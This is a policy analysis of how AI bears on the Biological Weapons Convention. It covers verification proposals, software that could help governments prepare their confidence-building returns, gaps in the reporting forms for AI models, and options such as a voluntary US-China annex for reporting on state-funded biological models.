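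The announcement surprised specialists, since the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and still opposed routine inspections. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it "unexpected". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, observed that Washington seemed ready to embrace verification after more than two decades of opposition, though its title suggests the author found little substance in the announcement. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, by Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) of the National Defense University in Washington, was much more favourable. It called the initiative a significant milestone for recognising both how complex biological threats have become and how technology might help where traditional monitoring falls short.

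A month later, on 22 October, the United States (2025) urged other countries, in a statement for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, to join it in "pioneering a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the Convention. The plan was now for a suite of tools instead of a single system, and verification was one of three purposes. Software that helps a small country draft its biosafety law would count as a tool for implementing the Convention, so the United States could fulfil this version of the plan without building anything that judges compliance.

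No government appears to have published a design since then. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley 2026), a March 2026 study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, found that the Convention's members had not gone beyond exploratory discussion of AI-enabled verification.

China's public position has hardly changed. Like Russia, it wants a legally binding verification mechanism negotiated by the members, and a system "pioneered" by one of them does not obviously qualify. On that view, a voluntary AI tool cannot replace a treaty, however capable the tool is.

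It would also be hard to build a system that everyone trusts. If American agencies trained it on secret intelligence, Chinese officials could not check why it had flagged a laboratory in China. If it used only public information, it would have far more American material in which to find problems, because the American returns are public and the Chinese ones apparently are not. A government could then reduce its chances of being flagged by publishing less.

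Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can improve how members collect, compare and interpret the information they already exchange, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

### How software could help governments write and read returns

Smith and colleagues worked out what that more modest help might look like, starting from the uneven reporting record. Of the 189 members, 136 have sent at least one return since 2020, but only 60 have sent one every year. They attribute this mostly to a shortage of staff and continuity rather than to political resistance. Help could be useful, for example, to an official who is new to the job and has to collect information from several ministries.

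Most of their suggestions are therefore for a country to use as it writes its return, before sending it to Geneva. One suggestion is to use a distributed ledger, a shared record (such as a blockchain) that makes later changes easy to detect.

| Task | What the software would do | What a person would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn old returns into data | Pull laboratory types, activities and laws out of scanned forms and free text, and put them in a consistent format | Check the results against the originals |
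| Compare one year with the next | Flag a laboratory whose details have changed, or a law that does not match the regulations the return cites | Find out whether the change is real |
| Combine answers from several ministries | Match categories that ministries define differently, and draft tables and summaries | Decide what the country will declare |
| Keep a record of versions | Store a time-stamped fingerprint of each document in the ledger | Decide which records to enter and who may see them |

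For example, a return might give a laboratory's containment unit as 200 square metres one year and 2,000 the next. The program would flag the change, and an official would call the laboratory to find out whether someone had typed an extra zero or there was a large new building. Without the check, a foreign analyst might be the first to notice. Customs services and financial regulators already use AI for similar paperwork, but in March 2026 Smith and colleagues knew of no government that had used such tools to support its reporting under the Convention.

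The same methods could help the countries that receive the returns, and might help them more, since so few officials read the returns now. A program could translate ten years of a neighbour's returns in an afternoon and list every change.

Members of the Convention may not pass on another country's return without its permission, so an official who pasted a restricted Chinese return into a commercial chatbot would arguably break the rules. Running a model on the ministry's own computers would avoid the problem. The State Department could easily afford this, but a foreign ministry with only two people working on disarmament might not manage it. Smith and colleagues worry about this gap between rich and poor members, and recommend that countries treat digital capacity as part of the peaceful cooperation they promised each other in Article X.

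The ledger would only let people check whether a published return is the same as the one the country originally sent. Every April, each country would deposit a hash of its return, which is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. If China decided in 2030 to publish its 2024 return in answer to the American complaint about marine toxins, other governments would already have their own copies, but journalists would need the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the text since China sent it. The hash could not show that the return was complete when China sent it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that even the surrounding data, such as when a file changed and who changed it, can be sensitive.

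### Why a better reader is not a verification system

In principle, AI could go beyond the returns and search scientific papers, satellite images and genetic databases for signs of a weapons programme. Smith and colleagues doubt that this would work as a test of compliance. The data are patchy and easy to misread, and peaceful and prohibited research often look the same.

Even a remarkably accurate AI system could produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 50,000 facilities worldwide have equipment or pathogens that a weapons programme could use, which fits the American estimate of tens of thousands, and five of them belong to secret weapons programmes. A system that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would produce about 505 alerts, 500 of them false. Somebody would have to investigate every alert, which brings back the American objections to routine inspections.

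Researchers are testing machine learning as a way to review surveillance video from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments agreed to let the agency install its cameras, and its inspectors can go and ask questions when the software flags something unusual. The Biological Weapons Convention has no cameras or inspectors, and no procedure for a country to contest an algorithm's findings about it. Smith and colleagues warn that without shared standards for choosing data and testing models, AI could deepen disagreements about compliance instead of settling them.

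The method might help with some disputes between the United States and China, such as the marine toxin complaint. A program could collect every paper on marine toxins by authors with Chinese military addresses and compare the list with what China has declared. If a laboratory had published twenty such papers but appeared nowhere in the returns, another government could ask Beijing a specific question about it, though that government would still not know what the work was for. A program that checked the American returns of the late 1990s for consistency, however, would probably have passed them, because all of them omitted the three secret projects.

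Automation might also make such questions easier to avoid. Smith and colleagues point out that software can make officials less involved with the data they submit, which makes it unclear who is responsible for a judgement. At present, a government that leaves out a laboratory has to say that somebody forgot or that the rules did not require an entry. If AI drafted the return, the government could blame the software, and outsiders could not tell whether that was true. This is a good reason to have a named official approve the final text, as the American agencies already do.

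### Who wants countries to report on AI

No government appears to have proposed an AI declaration as part of the confidence-building measures, and the proposals before the Geneva talks concern other subjects. The closest parallel is a suggestion, made at a side event in August 2026, that the measures might be used to track mirror biology, which would also mean reporting on a technology instead of a building.

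In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General told the Working Group that AI and other innovations make it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times. Khotcholava, writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that new measures under the Convention should cover. People who want the Convention to deal with AI have mostly asked for expert advice about it, rather than for each government to report what it is doing.

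In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, held a trial run of a scientific advisory body for the Convention, with AI as the subject. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions UNIDIR has since convened on the role of science and technology, which ranged from scientific advice to practical tools. An advisory body could tell members which kinds of model deserve attention and which are harmless. That advice would help members write specific questions for a declaration. Every country with a university would soon answer yes to a question as broad as "do you use AI in biology?", so the answers would not reveal what any particular government had built.

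Some analysts think any agreement on AI and bioweapons would be a waste of time. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls proposals for a treaty against AI-assisted bioweapons "disconnected from reality". This objection is stronger against a ban than against a declaration, because a ban on misusing AI would require someone to detect the misuse, while governments making a declaration would only have to describe work they are willing to admit to. A declaration would still miss the work they most want to hide, as the existing forms do.

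Governments may also be reluctant for practical reasons. Companies and universities do much of the relevant research, and a foreign ministry may not know which models they have trained. The exceptions for national security and business secrets that the United States wanted in 2023 would cover a large share of the most capable biological models.

AI companies already disclose some relevant information outside the treaty. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented cases of misuse that could support biological weapons development. It was the first time the company had done so. Google reported one user who had tried to produce a guide to developing a bioweapon. These disclosures concern customers, so other governments cannot learn from them what a state laboratory is doing with its own model.

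Anthropic's cases show how hard it is to judge purpose, even with much better information than a diplomat would get from one paragraph on Form A. Anthropic weighed technical features, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, against what it could learn about users, such as their institution and whether they were hiding their location. In one case, Claude supplied information that could have contributed to a weapon because the research was explicitly about attenuation (weakening a pathogen, as vaccine makers do).

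### What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The two governments began to talk about AI at the highest level in 2026, but outside the Convention. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed in May to launch an official dialogue on AI, confirming earlier remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that before the summit analysts had named AI-designed bioweapons as a concern the two leaders shared. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the summit's discussion of AI "surprisingly muted" and noted that China had announced the dialogue as an outcome while the United States had issued no similar statement.

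President Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a firmer agreement. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the summit produced few major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

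In November the two countries planned to use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and to create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

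Neither the Xinhua announcement in September nor Bessent's remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mention biology. The two governments do not appear to have issued an official joint statement on AI and biological weapons. An attack planned with an AI model's help could presumably count as an "AI-related incident", but the September announcement does not define the term.

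The new channel could still be useful for biology. The two governments can agree to exchange information about biological models without waiting for the other 187 members, perhaps years before a new form could come into use. The other members would learn nothing from a private exchange unless the two countries published it. The channel may also involve different officials from those who handle the Convention's reports, since Bessent runs the Treasury and the State Department compiles the American return.

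Nathan Paxton of NTI argued for putting biological weapons on the presidents' agenda while Xi was in Washington. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* draws on political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals more than on objective facts and tend to assume the worst of a rival. If the United States pursues superiority in AI and shuts China out, China may start to suspect American intentions in biology too and respond in ways that alarm Washington.

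Paxton does not show that any Chinese official reasons like this. But there is already an example on the US side, where the State Department listed China's probable ability to use public AI tools as a compliance concern. Declarations about AI might ease such suspicion by explaining what a programme is for. They might also increase it, since a state that already distrusts its rival would find a list of the rival's most capable biological models alarming.

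Unofficial contacts have gone further on the subject. NTI reports that experts from American and Chinese universities, companies and non-governmental organisations met in Beijing in November 2025, and that their discussions led to the joint statement of February 2026. The statement's first priority is preventing misuse by people outside government. It also calls for joint international work to assess emerging biological risks, including those that arise from combining AI with the life sciences. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association signed it, but neither can commit a government to report anything.

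## Testing the existing forms on AI-related biological research

None of the reporting forms mentions AI, but a government may still have to report work that uses it. A form applies whenever the work meets its trigger, whatever methods the scientists use. Whether a form covers AI-related biological research therefore depends on the exact wording of its trigger, which appears in the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012).

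That wording covers a state biodefence programme reasonably well. It covers an automated laboratory only if the laboratory operates at the highest containment level. It does not cover a design model built in a civilian public laboratory or a private company's general-purpose model.

### A state biodefence programme that uses AI

The first question in Form A, part 2, is whether the country has any national programme of biological defence research and development. The form lists nine areas that such a programme might include, among them treatment, detection and toxinology, and ends the list with "other related research". A defence laboratory that uses an AI model to design medicines is doing research on treatment, so its government should answer yes and describe the programme.

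The description has to cover aims, funding and "principal" activities, but not methods. A government could truthfully write "new treatments for toxin exposure" and leave out the AI model that produced them. A commercial data centre that trains the model for a few weeks would not need its own entry either, because it would not devote a substantial proportion of its resources to biodefence.

In the 1990s, the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which was negotiating the verification protocol, considered a wider rule. One draft would have had countries declare facilities taking part in defence programmes "regardless of the form of ownership or control". The word "all" appeared in brackets before "facilities". With that word, countries would have had to declare a small software contractor even if biodefence was a minor part of its business. The group's members never agreed on the text.

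### A design model built in a civilian public laboratory

In January 2025, a team led from the University of Washington, a public university, reported in *Nature* that it had used AI to design small proteins that block lethal snake venom toxins. The proteins protected mice. Suppose another public laboratory, with no link to a biodefence programme, uses money from a science ministry to build a model for this kind of work.

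No form requires the laboratory's government to report the model. Form A, part 1, applies only to maximum-containment laboratories, and part 2 only to biodefence. On Form C, the government could describe its policy on publishing biological research, and it might choose to include its policy on releasing models. But readers would not learn from a general policy that this laboratory or model existed.

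The opening paragraph of Form A, part 1, covers more laboratories than the instructions that follow it. It refers to laboratories with very high safety standards, and also to those that "specialize in permitted biological activities directly related to the Convention". A laboratory that designs proteins to block toxins arguably fits the second description. But the instructions ask for data only on maximum-containment facilities, and the United Nations guide for officials (2015) confirms that this is the strict requirement. A government that wanted to report a design laboratory voluntarily could still cite the opening paragraph, which members adopted by consensus.

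### An automated laboratory

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software chooses some or all of them, often by learning from previous results. Whether a government has to report such a laboratory depends on the laboratory's containment level. For a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the government would report the name, owner, funding and containment area, and describe the work in general terms. The government would report nothing about a laboratory at level 2, which is enough for much protein and cell research.

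A country with no level 4 laboratory completes a different part of the form, which includes a box for "any additional relevant information". The United States and China both have level 4 laboratories, so they do not complete that part. Countries with less advanced facilities therefore have a more obvious place to mention an automated laboratory.

Even a complete entry could mislead, because floor area is a poor guide to the output of a laboratory whose robots work all night. The form also has no field for customers, and some automated laboratories accept orders for experiments over the internet. If a foreign defence ministry ordered a series of tests this way, the host country might report the laboratory without mentioning the ministry. The ministry's government should cover the work in its biodefence summary, but would have to name the laboratory only if it met the "substantial proportion"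 test.

### A private company's general-purpose model

No form covers a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that can also plan experiments and write code, because the company that makes it has no containment laboratory, runs no national biodefence programme and produces no vaccines. If a defence institute bought access to the model, the institute's government would have to consider whether part of its biodefence programme was being carried out "under contract with industry", though an ordinary software licence probably would not count.

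Governments have agreed to report on private firms whose activities the forms cover. Form G covers vaccine plants "both governmental and non-governmental", and Form A, part 1, has a field for the company responsible for a laboratory. Private ownership therefore would not prevent governments from reporting on AI developers, but they have not added the training of models to the activities covered.

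| Work | Form triggered | Wording that decides it | What could go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| State biodefence programme that uses AI | A, part 2 | "biological defence research and development" | The model, its users and safeguards; minor contractors |
| Design model in a civilian public laboratory | None; Form C might cover general publication policy | "maximum containment"; "biological defence" | The laboratory and the model |
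| Automated laboratory | A, part 1, at level 4 only, unless it does biodefence work | "maximum containment" | Everything at lower levels; remote customers and the role of AI at level 4 |
| Private general-purpose model | None; Form E might cover a law that regulates it | No wording fits | The company, the model and its biological abilities |

### Why containment and defence are poor triggers for work on computers

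Biosafety levels exist to protect staff and neighbours from live pathogens. Training a model on genetic sequences involves no live pathogens, so it needs no containment, however useful or dangerous the model may be.

The forms were also designed to record things that are easy to count. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) distinguish a state's capacity for a weapons programme (facilities, staff and money) from its capability (knowledge and skill) and its intent. They consider capacity the easiest of the three to observe, and the biodefence form mostly covers capacity. A good AI model can greatly increase a laboratory's capability without any change in its floor area or headcount.

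A trigger that depends on whether work is for defence has a different problem. Suppose a government moves a protein model and the scientists who built it from its defence ministry to its health ministry. If the health ministry does not treat the work as part of the biodefence programme, the project drops out of the return, even though the model's capabilities have not changed. The government may have had other reasons for the move, but a foreign reader might reasonably wonder whether it was meant to hide the project.

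A better trigger would refer to the model itself. The United States introduced one in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, models from both countries had passed the threshold. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, used about six times the threshold amount of computing, and ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, used about ten times that amount.

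A computing threshold is easy to state and treats both countries alike, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on carefully chosen data might pose more danger than a large general one. Governments could therefore add a second trigger for reporting, covering any model, whatever its size, that a state builds or funds for work on dangerous pathogens or toxins. This trigger would depend on governments describing their own projects honestly, as the biodefence form already does.

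### A worked example: a model that designs antitoxins

Suppose the defence ministry of a fictional country runs an Institute for Protective Medicine. The institute trains a protein-design model to find antitoxins, here meaning proteins that attach to a toxin and stop it from working. The project is peaceful, and the official who completes Form A, part 2, answers every field honestly.

| Field | Entry |
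|---|---|
| **Part 2 (i)** Any national biodefence programme? | Yes |
| **Part 2 (ii)** 1. Objectives and principal activities | To protect soldiers and civilians against toxins and infectious diseases. Research on treatment, toxinology and diagnosis; no work in the other listed areas |
| 2. Total funding and source | $20 million, from the defence ministry |
| 3–4. Work under contract, and its share of funds | Yes; 30% |
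| 5. Contractors' objectives and research areas | Two universities and a company support research on treatment and diagnosis |
| 6. Organisation | Diagram showing that the institute reports to the ministry's medical directorate |
| 7. Facilities that need a separate form | One, the institute |
| **Part 2 (iii)** 1–2. Name and location | Institute for Protective Medicine, with its address and map position |
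| 3. Laboratory floor area | Level 2: 600 m²; level 3: 150 m²; level 4: none; total: 750 m² |
| 4 (i)–(iii). Personnel | 120 people: 30 military and 90 civilian; 60 scientists, 20 engineers, 25 technicians and 15 administrative and support staff |
| 4 (iv). Scientific disciplines | Biochemistry, toxicology, immunology, computer science |
| 4 (v). Contractor staff | About 8 |
| 4 (vi). Source of funding | Wholly the defence ministry |
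| 4 (vii). Funding levels | Research: $9 million; development: $3 million; test and evaluation: $2 million |
| 4 (viii). Publication policy | Scientists may publish after a security review |
| 4 (ix). Public papers from the past 12 months | Three, one of them on the computational design of antitoxins |
| 5. Biodefence work at the facility | Develops treatments for ricin and botulinum poisoning. No outdoor studies of aerosols |

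The return is complete, and a foreign official could learn much from it about money, people and toxins. But the only signs of the model are "computer science" in the list of disciplines and the subject of one paper. If the security review had blocked that paper, only "computer science" would remain. The form has no field for the institute's computers, although it requires the area of its laboratories to the square metre.

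A careful reader would still want to know:

- What did the institute train the model to do, and does it use the model for anything except antitoxins?
- Who can use the model, and has the institute given copies to anyone else?
- Did anyone assess how the model could be misused, and what safeguards followed?
- Did a university or company build part of it, and do those outside developers still have access?
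- How many of the designs did the institute make and test in a laboratory?

The institute could answer most of these questions under the last field of the form, which calls for a brief description of its work:

> The institute adapted a university's published protein model and uses it only to design antitoxins against two toxins. Fourteen employees can use the adapted model, and the institute logs each use. A company maintains the software but holds no copy of the model. A safety committee reviewed the project in March and restricted access to it. Staff made 90 designs in the laboratory and tested them on inactivated toxin.

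This adds about 70 words to the return and includes no protein sequence, model file or experimental method. It is still specific enough for other governments to follow up. They could ask why the number of users had grown from 14 to 200 a year later, or why the company's website described a different arrangement.

The paragraph would not settle every doubt, because "only to design antitoxins" describes how people use the model rather than what it can do. Anyone who understands well how a treatment works also has a better idea of how it might fail, and no wording on a form can change that.

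### Four ways to report more

The two governments could add such details to existing fields, list AI-related laws on Form E, attach the same voluntary annex to both returns, or persuade the other members to adopt a new form.

| Route | Consent needed | Comparability | Sensitivity | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More detail in existing fields | The reporting government's | Low: each country writes what it likes | Low to moderate: the government chooses what to add | Low to moderate: readers can look for matching papers and contracts |
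| AI-related laws on Form E | The reporting government's | Moderate: same boxes, but little content | Low: most laws are public | High for the text of a law, low for its effect |
| Voluntary annex | The American and Chinese governments' | High between the two countries | Moderate to high: specific answers about named projects | Moderate: each side can compare answers and ask questions |
| New form | Every member's | High, if countries read the questions alike | High: every member must answer | Low to moderate: more countries' answers to compare, but no body to check them |

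A government could add **more detail in existing fields** of the return due by 15 April 2027. The UN guide suggests optional extra information for some forms and lets governments send an addendum later if they run out of time. In August 2025 a Russian delegate told the Working Group that Russia's returns already include information beyond what the forms require, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025).

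However, free text is hard to compare. Smith and colleagues note that returns arrive as a mix of scanned pages, electronic templates and narrative annexes, which already makes it harder to compare countries and years. If a return did not mention a model, readers could not tell whether the country had none or had chosen not to report one.

**AI-related laws on Form E.** The last row of Form E covers biosafety and biosecurity, and a footnote counts guidelines among the "other measures" that a government can declare. Another footnote defines biosecurity according to the latest World Health Organization guidance or an equivalent. The 2024 edition of that guidance gives more attention to new technologies, including AI, so the row's scope has arguably grown without any negotiation in Geneva.

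The United States could use the row to mention a California law from September 2025, which requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of AI helping with biological weapons. China could mention its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document whose second version, also from September 2025, discusses the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons. But both countries presumably tick "yes" for biosecurity already, so the entry would add new information only if they attached an explanation.

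Some people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought that descriptions of how laws work in practice would build more confidence than the present lists. In 2011, Canada and Switzerland made a related proposal to explore judging compliance partly by examining a country's whole regulatory programme. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2013* (2013) calls this "an interesting approach". For AI, a government could explain who reviews a risky model and how often reviewers have demanded changes. This would still leave a gap where military laboratories follow separate rules, as they do in China.

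The United States and China could agree on a voluntary annex with a page of questions, such as the five about the antitoxin model, and on a shared rule for when to answer them. Each country could send the annex with its return as a PDF, which the Convention's electronic platform accepts. They would also have to agree on whether both annexes would be public.

The closest precedent is a set of guidelines that nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on in 1997, under which each publishes annual figures for its civil plutonium on a common form. The arrangement is voluntary and has no inspectors of its own. It produced comparable figures for many years, but China stopped after reporting its stock for the end of 2016. An annex can therefore work without a treaty, though a country can then stop reporting without violating any treaty obligation. Other governments will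 at least notice when a regular report stops.

Smaller groups have also gone beyond the Convention's forms. Stiefel and colleagues count 43 countries that have taken part in six voluntary peer reviews since France ran the first in 2013. They recommend using such coalitions to test ideas before asking every member to adopt them. An annex could serve the same purpose, since two or three years of real answers would show which questions were useful and which officials misunderstood.

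A new form would allow the widest comparison, and some governments are open to larger changes. In the August 2025 debate, Britain said it could favour expanding Forms A, E and G, and Switzerland wanted to examine each form and consider additional ones. But a new form would need consensus, and governments would probably remove the most revealing questions to get it. On the route that delegates discussed in 2026, the form could not come into use before 2033.

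In the same debate, Bhutan asked the support unit to consult countries that struggle with the forms before members change them. Most countries could probably tick "nothing to declare" on an AI form, but an official in each country would first have to find out whether any university there had trained a relevant model.

The annex is the best compromise for the United States and China, because it needs only their two signatures and both would answer the same questions. Neither government has publicly shown interest in an annex. Either could start alone by adding a paragraph to Form A, part 2, and inviting the other to do the same.

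### Would declarations create false confidence?

A country can report regularly and still break the treaty. According to Stiefel and colleagues, only nine members have submitted a report every year since 1987. One is Russia, whose record includes reports the Soviet Union submitted while running a secret biological weapons programme.

Declarations about AI could mislead readers in the same way. A government might describe one harmless antitoxin model in detail and omit another that worried its own scientists. Busy officials abroad might take the detailed entry as a sign of general openness.

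But a specific false statement is risky for the government that makes it. If a defence ministry reports that 14 people can use a model, and a defector or a leaked contract shows that 200 can, other governments have evidence that it lied. If the ministry reports nothing, they have only an omission, which the ministry can blame on the forms. This argument hardly applies to vague entries such as "the programme uses AI responsibly".

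### Could a declaration help an enemy?

Readers can learn from an entry about antitoxins which toxins a country is trying to treat, and so guess where its medicines are weak. This problem already exists because the present form requires governments to name the toxins they study. Adding the number of people who can use a model reveals little more about the country's defences.

The danger is greater if a declaration includes information that somebody could use to do harm. Stiefel and colleagues report that some experts fear even an agreed description of a modern weapons programme could become a playbook, or a list of signs for a secret programme to avoid. Governments can reduce the risk by describing purpose, access and oversight, and leaving out sequences, model files and laboratory methods.

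Safety tests are harder to report. If a government reports that its model gave dangerous answers in a test, it tells thieves which model to steal. It could report only that a test took place and who carried it out, but then readers would not learn whether the model was safe. The objection is partly right here, and the results do not belong in a public return.

### Companies and their secrets

Companies may fear that foreign competitors will learn from a declaration. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding expect their proposal for outside audits of biological facilities to raise similar fears of espionage and lost competitiveness. Governments have long dealt with such fears under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Private chemical plants have reported through their governments since 1997, under rules that protect confidential information.

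Anthropic and OpenAI have already published the kind of information an annex would need, without having to reveal how to build their models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it decided to treat as highly capable in biology.

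Voluntary company reports are uneven, though. Google was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about how they manage severe risks. The following March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Companies also choose their own tests, so a reader comparing two reports often cannot tell which model is riskier. A common set of questions would make the reports easier to compare, but competition would still tempt companies to delay their answers.

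Foreign ministries may not know about private models, though governments are beginning to learn more. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register many of the services they offer to the public. But the rules mainly concern the content those services produce for the public, and they exempt models that an organisation uses only for its own research. China's foreign ministry might therefore know as little about a protein model inside a Chinese drug company as the State Department knows about one inside a Boston company.

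The practical place to begin is with models that the state builds, funds or buys for biological work. A government should know about these models, and they are the most relevant to suspicions about a state weapons programme. Reporting only these would leave out many of the most capable private models. Governments could say so in the annex, so that readers don't assume the list covers every model in the country.

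### How anyone could check

No inspector would visit the antitoxin institute, but other records could support or contradict its return. Stiefel and colleagues suggest using scientific papers, patents, DNA orders and AI companies' logs of requests to their models. In 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than civilian users needed. The documents helped force Iraq to admit to its programme, although they did not prove that it had made weapons.

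Automated laboratories may be the easiest of the four cases to check, if their owners cooperate. Smith and colleagues describe how modern laboratories record inventories, equipment use and access electronically. A robot's log could show whether it had tested 90 designs or 9,000. An institute that runs its own model on its own computers is much harder to check, because no outside company has a log of the model's use. The American and Chinese governments would also be unlikely to let each other read their AI companies' logs.

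Bijl and colleagues propose judging facilities by visible practices instead of trying to prove intent. Assessors would score each facility from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and could then average the scores. The scores could help a government write useful entries about safeguards, but averaging them is a mistake, and readers should look at each one separately. A laboratory that scored 4 on technical risk and 1 on the other three indicators would average 1.75, which would make an alarming risk look like a minor weakness.

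Even a good comparison has no effect if nobody asks about it. In the late 2024 poll of national contact points, 77% of respondents saw value in discussing the returns collectively. Members have not agreed on what information such a discussion could use. When they considered having the support unit compile facts about the returns, Iran wanted to exclude open sources. Under that restriction, the unit could not compare the institute's entry with its published papers, and each government would have to do so itself.

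### When a report becomes an accusation

A hostile government could quote an honest entry out of context. For example, the headline "Defence institute trains AI on deadly toxins" would describe the antitoxin project accurately but still be very misleading. Shearer and colleagues found a similar worry about Russia's proposal to report military laboratories abroad. One interviewee was interested in the information in principle, but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive and the risk that somebody would use the answers for disinformation.

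Keeping quiet does not prevent accusations either. In August 2025 Belarus used the debate on the returns to ask about BioCity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania. It wanted to be sure that "dual use developments" were impossible there, which no biotechnology park could guarantee. Belarus hoped that Lithuania would provide information through the confidence-building measures once the park opened. A return would at least put Lithuania's account on record before a dispute grew, and let other governments judge whether any further questions from Belarus were in good faith.

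An unrelated dispute can also interrupt reporting. China stopped sending data to the UN's voluntary register of arms transfers in 1998 because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan there, and resumed only in 2007. A similar dispute over whether a laboratory in Taiwan belonged in an annex could halt the exchange for years. The two governments would do well to agree in advance on how either can object in writing to an entry while both continue to report.
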